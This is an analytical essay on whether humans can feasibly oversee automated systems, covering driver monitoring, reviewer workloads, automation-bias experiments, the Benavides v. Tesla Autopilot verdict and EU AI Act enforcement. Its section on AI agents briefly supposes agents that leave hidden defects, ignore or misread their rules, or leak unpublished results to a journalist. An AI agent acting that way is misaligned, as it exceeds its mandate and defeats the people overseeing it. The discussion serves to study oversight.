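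Better monitoring seems to help. Research published by VDA, the German car industry's association, compared hands-free Level 2 systems with those that require hands on the wheel. Drivers of the hands-free cars watched the road about as well or better, and they took no longer to intervene when the system reached its limits. The researchers thought monitoring drivers' eyes could make up for the physical disadvantage of having their hands off the wheel. The industry has an interest in this conclusion.

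Even good monitoring has limits. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested a system that combined Regulation 171's five-second limit with Euro NCAP's test for repeated glances. Their 45 participants each completed five 25-minute simulator drives over about two weeks. The researchers considered the number of critical responses alarming when the automation failed without warning.

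A monitor cannot catch everything, partly because its warning can come too late. At 62 mph, a car travels 140 metres before a five-second limit triggers the first warning. If a stationary vehicle comes into view just as the driver looks away, and the driver takes two seconds to respond to the warning, the vehicle must have been visible from nine seconds away for the driver to stop. Most hazards in NHTSA's sample were visible for less than nine seconds.

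Nkusi and colleagues also found that drivers who had experienced the car's limits monitored it better and intervened better. In one of their two studies, the car handled every ordinary situation, while in the other it sometimes reached a limit and alerted the driver to take over four seconds before it switched off. The two studies used different drivers, and nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so the size of the benefit on real roads is uncertain. But the result suggests that drivers may stay more alert when a car occasionally needs help than when it almost never does.

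Smaller measures may also help. In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) concluded from recordings of brain activity that reading road-sign messages aloud may help on monotonous drives. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, an evidence review on the UK government's website, recommends clearer interfaces, better monitoring and more training. It also reports that many drivers have a limited understanding of what they are supposed to do.

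Drivers can put their phones away and avoid using the system when tired, but they have much less control over how long, uneventful supervision affects their attention. The manufacturer chooses how often the car involves them, what counts as paying attention and what happens when they stop, so it can remove more of the cause of inattention than they can.

### Too many cases

A reviewer who has to check 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, even with no breaks. If a proper check takes four minutes, one reviewer can finish only 120 of those cases in a day, and checking all 300 would take two and a half full-time reviewers.

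An organisation could also divide the time unevenly. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of 250 routine cases would have 4.6 minutes for each of the other 50. This works only if most of the errors are among those 50. The deployer can set the schedule but relies on the provider's software to flag doubtful outputs.

AI systems can differ a lot in how much human review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In a batch of 300 cases, that would mean checking about 118 for the first system and 89 for the second. A deployer that compared only accuracy would miss this difference in workload.

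More accurate software is not necessarily easier to check. If the tool gets 2% of its outputs wrong, the reviewer has six errors to find each day. At 0.2%, there are about three in a five-day week. People are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of checking highly accurate output can rise as a result. It cites an analysis showing that employers would have to pay supervisors more to keep them vigilant as AI improves, and adds that there is a limit to how much even motivated supervisors can check.

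The overall result can still be safer with more reliable software. A reviewer who catches half of 30 weekly errors lets 15 through. If better software makes only three errors a week, only three get through even if the reviewer misses them all. But that improvement comes from the software, and the employer should not count the reviewer as a working safeguard.

Reviewers cannot do much about any of this beyond reporting that they are overloaded, whereas the deployer controls both the staffing and the caseload.

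### Too little information

A reviewer with plenty of time may still not know which outputs to question. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on this problem with working professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

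The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well. About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

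The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed the generic AI's advice as readily as the other group followed the fair AI's. Professionals who decided alone had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. The overrides did not remove the AI's discrimination, but an employer that measured oversight by counting them might have concluded that the oversight was working.

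The experiment is good evidence that a professional's presence is not enough, but weaker evidence that professionals could never do the job, because the set-up gave them little help. The payments rewarded choosing productive applicants, not treating applicants fairly, and nobody told participants afterwards whether they had chosen well. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for this feedback and for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, also calls for clearer guidelines and continuous monitoring of outcomes. An employer could provide both. The provider could remove gender and nationality from the inputs, although this lowered the hiring model's measured accuracy from 91% to 85%, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

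AI assistance can improve people's results even when they do not catch its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly. The gain on the questions it had answered incorrectly was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Participants adopted the suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the difference, but not nearly well enough to be a reliable check.

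The questions were difficult, and even participants who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer either won't learn it from a warning against trusting the AI. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as the original document or a second opinion.

It is hard to know how far such results apply to a hospital or a hiring department. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most discussion of AI oversight relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks or largely conceptual arguments. Doctors may do better than participants in an experiment when they know the patient, or worse at the end of a night shift.

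### AI agents

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with limited human involvement. An agent that manages recruitment, for example, might search for candidates, rank them, email them and arrange interviews. The person overseeing it may have too little time, too many actions to follow and too little information about why the agent took them.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, so more time would not necessarily have helped them. Others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

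A better interface may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants who were given a long record of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. A provider that tested only speed and user satisfaction would have considered the new interface a success.

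Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) presuppose a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. Overseers can interpret and override an output only if they can understand the system's behaviour in time. A stop button may not help if nobody has anticipated the situation that requires it. Reversing the agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions have no such state. For example, a recruiter can delete an interview from a calendar but cannot undo a rejection email that the applicant has already read.

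Gardhouse and colleagues also point to a conflict between oversight and the reason for using an agent, because an agent saves little work if a person has to approve every step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Control at that pace may be feasible, but it becomes harder as organisations give agents longer tasks.

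One reply is to do more of the oversight before the agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a secretary agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. At 40 emails an hour, the head would have 90 seconds to check each one and no time for anything else. Reviewing only weekly totals would free her time, but might not reveal that the agent had sent unpublished results to a journalist.

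Under their proposal, she would set out what the agent may and must not do, which values should guide it and when it has to ask her. It might answer scheduling requests by itself but forward every journalist's email to her. Afterwards she would inspect the records, including the agent's stated reasons, and revise the rules. She would still intervene while the agent is working, but only in the situations she had specified. Baum and colleagues see this as a complement to ordinary oversight and consider it arguably compatible with Article 14.

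The approach depends heavily on her foresight. A rule for when the agent should ask for help has much the same weakness as a stop button, because somebody has to anticipate the problem. The agent may also misunderstand the rule or fail to follow it, and she may overlook the failure when she reads the records. Baum and colleagues discuss these failures and the danger that carefully written rules will create an illusion of control. Their account is philosophical, and they leave empirical research for later.

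Limiting what an agent can do is more robust than giving it instructions. The recruitment agent can't send a rejection by mistake if it has no access to the system that sends them, even if nobody predicted the mistake. The provider has to make such limits possible and the deployer has to choose them, since the individual overseer often can't do either. It is less clear that the Act requires deployers to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the general duty to follow the provider's instructions clearly extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms.

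### Hard, badly designed or impossible

A trial is the best way to find out whether a failure came from the person or from the task. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

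Some supervision is hard, but competent people with proper support can do it reliably, just as a radiologist can reliably read a clear image given enough time. An occasional miss is a reason to take care and perhaps to add a second reader.

Other supervision tasks are infeasible now but would become feasible with a better set-up. For example, a reviewer may need four minutes per case but get 96 seconds, which the deployer can change. A driver's small steering correction may switch off the car's automated steering without alerting the driver, which the manufacturer has to fix. Before calling such a task impossible, a provider or deployer should test the same people with a smaller caseload, better information or a different design.

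For a few tasks, neither a more conscientious overseer nor better screens, training or staffing would be enough. Nobody can correct a dangerous action that finishes before they can react, or identify a slight statistical bias from a single application. These tasks need another form of supervision, such as an automatic safeguard, a limit set in advance or a review of many decisions together. If none of these can keep the risk acceptable, the remaining option is not to use the system for that task.

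## How a jury divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided in *Benavides v. Tesla* that the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, bore 67% of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash and Tesla bore 33%. The jury had to rely on evidence about one driver, the car's data and what experts could infer from them, because a court cannot rerun a crash with a hundred competent drivers to see how many would have prevented it.

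### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from work, from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. Near the end of the trip, after dark, he was on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road where people often walk and vehicles stop at the roadside. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida reviewed the evidence in her main pretrial ruling, the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

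Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on this road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h), while Autopilot kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025), he was on the phone with American Airlines trying to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it.

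The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee's car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died. Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her, was seriously injured.

McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) if he had been watching the road. An attentive driver would have had plenty of time to stop, since covering that distance takes about 11 seconds at 62 mph and 15 seconds at the 45 mph McGee had overridden.

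Tesla's data, however, showed that McGee had a long record of inattention. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the roughly three months he owned the car. But shifting into park and back into drive counted as a new drive, so he would pull over, reset the system and continue, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another when he hit the Tahoe.

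### The claims that reached the jury

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Tesla asked Bloom to reject all four claims before trial. A judge can do this only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, so her June 2025 order settled what the jury could consider, without finding that Autopilot was defective.

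Bloom dismissed the manufacturing claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. She also dismissed the misrepresentation claim because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said.

The design and warning claims went to trial. In Florida, plaintiffs can prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under this test, they don't have to prove that a better design was available. The Benavides plaintiffs relied mainly on two experts: Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs crashes, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems.

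**Unsuitable roads.** The owner's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could switch it on along Card Sound Road, which has cross traffic and sharp curves. The car could identify the type of road from its location, and Autosteer already would not engage if the driver's seatbelt was unfastened or a door was open. General Motors restricted its system to suitable roads, and the NTSB had recommended such limits after the Williston crash.

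Tesla replied that under SAE guidance the driver decides when to use a Level 2 system, and that General Motors' system needed stricter safeguards because it was hands-free. Bloom thought the jury could weigh the difference between the two systems. She reasoned that even if the driver was responsible for deciding when to use a system, letting people use it where it was not designed to work could still be more dangerous.

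Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. Tesla argued that any delay in its warnings was irrelevant because the car had detected McGee's hands during the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs replied that relying on hand detection was the problem, because McGee had a hand on the wheel while looking at the floor. Cummings said a camera system would have detected that he was looking away.

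Moore argued that each strikeout should have disabled Autopilot for a week. McGee might then have had no Autopilot on the day of the crash, or might have driven more carefully to avoid losing it. Nobody could know which, and Moore's evidence on how drivers respond to long suspensions was weak because it came partly from undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. But McGee used Autopilot for at least 84% of his driving time and reset it within minutes, so he would plausibly have worked to keep it. Bloom also noted that Tesla had since introduced one-week suspensions.

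The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Cummings found that it had detected the stop sign when it was 61 metres, or about 2.2 seconds, away. A driver who took two seconds to respond to an alarm at that point would have started braking just before the sign. Since the Tahoe was on the far side of the junction, even a late alarm could have reduced the force of the impact.

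Tesla said its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented this crash. Its expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo at night as they approached the side of a parked vehicle at about 60 mph. Judge Bloom allowed the night tests but excluded slower daytime ones as too different from the crash. The expert had switched off the cars' driver-assistance systems, which was a fair comparison only if McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled Autopilot's braking. The parties disagreed about whether it had, so Bloom left that question to the jury.

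### Warnings nobody read and a name everybody knew

Tesla's manual contained pages of warnings, including one that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph, and that relying on it to avoid a collision could result in serious injury or death. McGee never read the warnings, which under Florida law would normally defeat a claim that they were inadequate.

Bloom let the claim go ahead because a warning can be defective if people are unlikely to find it. The manual was an electronic document on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings said it was difficult to access. McGee did see messages to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but Bloom considered them instructions rather than warnings because they did not include the possible consequences of disobeying.

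Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the jury instead had to consider whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and that Tesla's marketing was evidence that it was not.

Tesla said in a partly staged 2016 commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. That year, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash, he predicted that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety".

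There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, and he did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car. The marketing could still help prove the failure-to-warn claim, because whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would understand. However, the bystanders could not sue over the statements themselves.

Tesla had also surveyed 675 drivers in Germany, and 47 of them, about one in 14, thought Autopilot meant that the car could drive itself. The survey suggests that most people understood the name, but a misunderstanding this common is still serious when the driver is the main safeguard.

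Training was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Moore could not say what training would have helped, so Bloom excluded his opinion that Tesla's training was insufficient. She admitted a similar opinion from Cummings, who pointed out that McGee had received no training and that Tesla's experts acknowledged drivers mostly learned by trial and error.

### Why McGee's negligence did not end the case

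Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent it in the last five seconds. They also accepted that he might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

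Bloom still sent the case to trial because, under Florida law, a legal cause must be a substantial factor in the injury but need not be the only or main one. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent, and that he would probably have paid more attention if Tesla had reduced the risks its critics had identified.

McGee's testimony helped both sides because he accepted responsibility for driving but still expected the car to catch his mistakes. He knew the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to notice stop signs. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car.

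The plaintiffs argued that manufacturers have to guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that a driver's negligence would relieve Tesla of all liability only if it was bizarre or extraordinary. After 23 strikeouts, it was hard to call McGee's inattention bizarre or extraordinary. McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last few seconds, but Moore testified that if the car had braked or sounded an alarm once it detected the obstacles, there would have been time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Long before then, Tesla had also chosen which roads Autopilot would work on and how easily a driver could reset it.

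The verdict shows that a driver's duty to supervise does not necessarily protect the company that designed the system from liability. McGee accepted that duty and failed to carry it out, but the jury still held Tesla liable.

The verdict does not show that supervision was infeasible. The jury did not have to decide that, and the junction was in view for 11 seconds, which suggests that a driver who was looking could have stopped easily. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design encouraged McGee to stop looking. It is harder to determine whether a competent driver could have stayed attentive through months of long commutes on Autopilot, and one driver's inattention is not enough evidence to settle it.

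The verdict came from one jury applying Florida law and does not bind juries in other cases. Jurors do not explain their percentages, so a carmaker cannot tell from Tesla's 33% how much of the blame came from the choice of roads, the monitoring or the warnings.

### How the award adds up

Florida applies comparative fault, a rule that divides damages among parties by their percentage share of the blame. Law360's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, puts the total verdict at $329 million. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others, leaving $129 million in compensatory damages for the harm itself. The compensatory damages were $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's death.

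Tesla owes only its share of the compensatory damages:

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million, or about $42.6 million

The jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla alone, so McGee's share of the fault does not reduce them. Tesla's total is therefore about $242.6 million, which news reports usually round to $243 million. Marquette Law School (2025) reported the same 67–33 split and a judgment of more than $42 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages.

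McGee's 67% share comes to about $86.4 million, but he may not have paid that much, because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled for an undisclosed sum before Tesla's trial.

Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was well below $60 million, so refusing the offer looks like a costly mistake only because of the punitive damages.

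To win punitive damages in Florida, plaintiffs need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and a carmaker must have shown a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom had let the jury consider these damages because Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, even though the NTSB had recommended it and Tesla had the technology to do it. She also cited public statements that arguably misrepresented the system's risks and limits.

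### Tesla's challenge to the verdict

In August 2025, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that McGee had overridden or ignored every safety feature, and that no vehicle would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It also argued that the Model S had met or exceeded industry standards, and that the experts were only guessing that a different design would have changed McGee's behaviour.

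Tesla also warned that other carmakers might not offer a safety feature if they had to pay for the few reckless drivers it may embolden, even if it protects many more people. This is a reasonable concern about emergency braking, which works without encouraging anyone to look away. It is less persuasive about the rule that let McGee reset Autopilot after each strikeout, because a longer suspension would not have taken any safety feature away from an attentive driver.

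Tesla also argued that the trial had been unfair because the plaintiffs' lawyers had distracted the jury with Musk's predictions about future cars, crashes unlike McGee's, and accusations about how the company had handled the car's data. It said Bloom had already rejected the claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed data in bad faith, so the jury should never have heard that accusation.

Tesla contested the punitive damages by citing *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled that the plaintiff in that case could not seek punitive damages, finding that Autopilot was state of the art and that Tesla had no reason to know it was likely to cause death or serious injury. Tesla considered the two cases practically identical. It added that the $200 million in punitive damages was almost 10,000 times the comparable civil penalty of $21,000 per vehicle.

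Tesla also argued for a smaller award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla said the cap should be based only on its own share of the compensatory damages. It argued that the US Constitution set an even lower limit, equal to that share. It also wanted total compensatory damages cut to $69 million, mainly by reducing Angulo's from $70 million to $15 million. Angulo's lawyers had asked for $54 million.

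The table shows what each outcome would cost Tesla, in millions of dollars.

| Outcome | Total compensatory damages | Tesla's 33% | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's award | 129 | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 129 | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 129 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| The same limit, with lower compensatory damages | 69 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 45.5 |
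| No punitive damages | 129 | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |

The cap's effect depends on the figure it is based on. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so a cap calculated that way would not reduce the award.

The plaintiffs had answered many of these points before the trial. They claimed only that Tesla could easily have built "a far less deadly" car, not a perfect one. They cited General Motors' restrictions as evidence that limiting the roads where drivers could use Autopilot was feasible. On punitive damages, they argued that Tesla had known since 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot and had delayed fixing the problem to keep collecting data from customers' cars.

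Bloom had also distinguished *Banner* before the trial. The Florida court had ruled at an earlier stage of that case and apparently had no evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers, that other manufacturers had avoided them, or that Tesla could have done the same. Tesla replied after the trial that the evidence supporting punitive damages had not held up before the jury.

In February 2026, Bloom rejected Tesla's motion. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside.

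### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and several groups filed briefs supporting it. One was the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business-friendly law and summarised its argument in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (July 2026). The foundation contends that the punitive award violates Florida law and due process because Tesla did nothing reprehensible, and it stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

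That last point is weaker than it sounds, because percentages of fault divide responsibility for causing the injuries, while punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved. A company could be responsible for a third of an accident and still have shown a reckless disregard for life, and the real dispute is whether Tesla did.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to apply Florida's three-to-one cap, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage innovations that benefit society. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* also supports reversal, on behalf of the chamber and groups representing insurers, technology companies and advocates of limits on lawsuits.

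The Eleventh Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. It could uphold the finding that Tesla was partly at fault and still throw out most of the award, because more than four-fifths of it is punitive damages.

### Other Autopilot cases

Tesla had successfully blamed drivers before. Marquette Law School notes that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party. Benavides and Angulo had no part in McGee's choices to buy the car, switch on Autopilot and pick up his phone. This may have made the jury more willing to hold Tesla responsible, although the evidence about road limits and strikeouts also differed.

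Other cases have ended before a jury could decide. Tesla settled with the family of a driver named Huang, who had been playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in June 2026 Tesla settled a case over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving.

The same article describes a settlement in the Mendoza case, reported in September 2026. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was driving a Model S on a California motorway at about 4 a.m. in February 2023, with Autopilot on. The car was going around 70 mph when it hit a fire engine parked across the lanes at the scene of an earlier accident. Mendoza died and his brother Caleb was seriously injured.

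The family argued that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements had misled customers. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their claim that Tesla had concealed information but let them pursue one for fraudulent misrepresentation. IT之家 reports that he considered the name misleading and held that Musk's public statements could support a legal claim. He did not decide whether Tesla had committed fraud.

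The misrepresentation claim may have survived partly because Mendoza was a Tesla driver, so his family could argue that he had relied on the company's statements. The bystanders in *Benavides* had not relied on them. A driver can therefore bring a claim over a misleading name itself, but in Florida an injured pedestrian can use the name only as evidence for a different claim.

IT之家 attributes the settlement to Chhabria's ruling. The ruling may have been the cause, but Tesla settled 16 months after it, and the *Benavides* verdict came in between. The terms are confidential. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and it doesn't assign percentages of blame that other courts or carmakers could learn from.

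Florida's legislature also considered Senate Bill 1616, sponsored by Senator Tom Leek. The bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in specified circumstances. 快科技 reports that it died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, a few weeks after Bloom upheld the verdict, but that Leek could reintroduce it in a later session.

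## Who is fined and who pays under EU law

The jury in *Benavides* punished Tesla and compensated the victims in the same verdict, but EU law separates punishment from compensation. Under the AI Act, public authorities can order changes to an AI system and fine the companies responsible for it, but the fines do not go to the people the system harmed. Those people have to claim compensation under other laws, sometimes from a company that no authority has fined.

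### What an authority can order

Under *Article 79*, which the European Commission publishes online, a market surveillance authority must check whether an AI system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the system from the national market. A ban counts as justified unless another country's authority or the Commission objects within three months.

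Fifteen working days is very little time to redesign a review screen and test it with recruiters. If a hiring tool leaves recruiters seven seconds to review each application, its provider could probably cap each recruiter's daily caseload within those fifteen days. A provider whose tool makes errors that recruiters cannot see might have to withdraw it. Deployers also count as operators, so an authority could presumably order an employer to assign more recruiters.

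A system can also comply with the Act and still be dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 82* then requires the authority to make the operator take all appropriate measures to remove the risk. The operator must correct every such system it has made available in the EU. The Commission decides whether the national measure was justified.

Article 82 could matter a great deal when people cannot feasibly supervise a system. If a provider follows the official standard on human oversight but trained radiologists with enough time still miss the software's errors, an authority could use Article 82 to demand a fix without proving a breach. It could not fine the provider for selling the system, because fines require a breach.

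The Article 79 procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties but not this procedure. An authority can therefore investigate a hiring tool now, but it cannot find a breach of Article 14 or 26 until those articles apply.

The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, also changed who investigates. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a model developer sells its own hiring tool, the AI Office supervises the developer while a national authority supervises the employer. The AI Office would examine the review screen and the national authority would examine the recruiters' caseload, although both may have contributed to the oversight failure. This change doesn't apply to AI in products covered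 by Annex I, so national authorities still supervise the hospital's scan-reading system.

### How large the fines can be

Under the current text of Article 99, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a provider that breaches its duties under Article 16 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Those duties include making the system comply with Article 14. The same limit applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two figures.

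| Company | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational with a turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| Large employer with a turnover of €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| Small software company with a turnover of €10 million | €300,000 | €300,000 |

The small software company could not keep selling its product unchanged just by paying the fine, even if the fine cost less than a redesign. Under Article 79, the authority can also order the company to correct the product.

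Article 99 sets no specific maximum fine for some breaches, such as skipping the fundamental rights impact assessment, so the penalty for these depends largely on national law. Each member state also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. A public and a private hospital could overload their radiologists in the same way, and only the private one might be fined. Article 99's list of maximum fines does not include employees such as the radiologists.

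When setting a fine, the authority must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also consider the company's degree of responsibility, given the technical and organisational measures it took. A hospital that staffed its radiology department well could use the last factor to argue that the software's design was the main problem.

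The authority could fine both the provider and the hospital heavily for separate breaches, or fine neither, because it does not have to divide up 100% of the blame, as a Florida jury does.

### Proving that oversight was ineffective

An authority can easily check that a hospital assigned a radiologist and provided training. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) calls such procedures a poor proxy for whether the person can really overrule the system. Conformity assessments before sale have the same weakness. Bauer runs a compliance firm, which has an interest in the subject.

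A single wrong decision by a radiologist proves little, because the radiologist may have trusted the software too much or made the same mistake independently. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing how people perform with and without the software. Bauer cites a trial by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Wang and colleagues attributed 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias. An authority investigating one accident would have to arrange such a comparison.

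Logs can help show how often human oversight misses errors, but not why. Suppose a radiologist checks 240 scans a day, or 4,800 in a month of 20 working days. Later diagnoses show that the software wrongly reported "no bleeding" on 50 of these scans, and the logs show that the radiologist accepted 45 of those 50 results.

The authority could mix the 50 scans with others and give the full set to other competent radiologists. If they catch five of the errors with two minutes per scan and 40 with four minutes, the hospital's caseload is probably to blame. If they still catch only five with four minutes, the authority should look at the software's screen and the images. People who know they are being tested may be unusually careful, so a poor result would be fairly strong evidence that the task was infeasible.

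Such re-enactments will often be too slow and expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert testimony for now. They think standardised tests for automation bias might eventually help, but they urge caution because psychologists still disagree about how well the Implicit Association Test, which measures unconscious associations, predicts behaviour.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the EU's Court of Justice relies heavily on evidence from the parties. When the science is uncertain, the Court has considered experts' credentials, their fields, and whether they work for public or private institutions. A provider's own study of its review screen might therefore carry less weight than a university's.

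A deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but the AI Office has five years to act against the companies it supervises. Unless other laws require longer storage, an employer could lawfully delete the best evidence, the time stamps, well before an investigation begins.

In hiring, an authority would do better to test whether recruiters notice planted errors, such as a score that ignores half of an applicant's work history, than to argue about who deserved the job.

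### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

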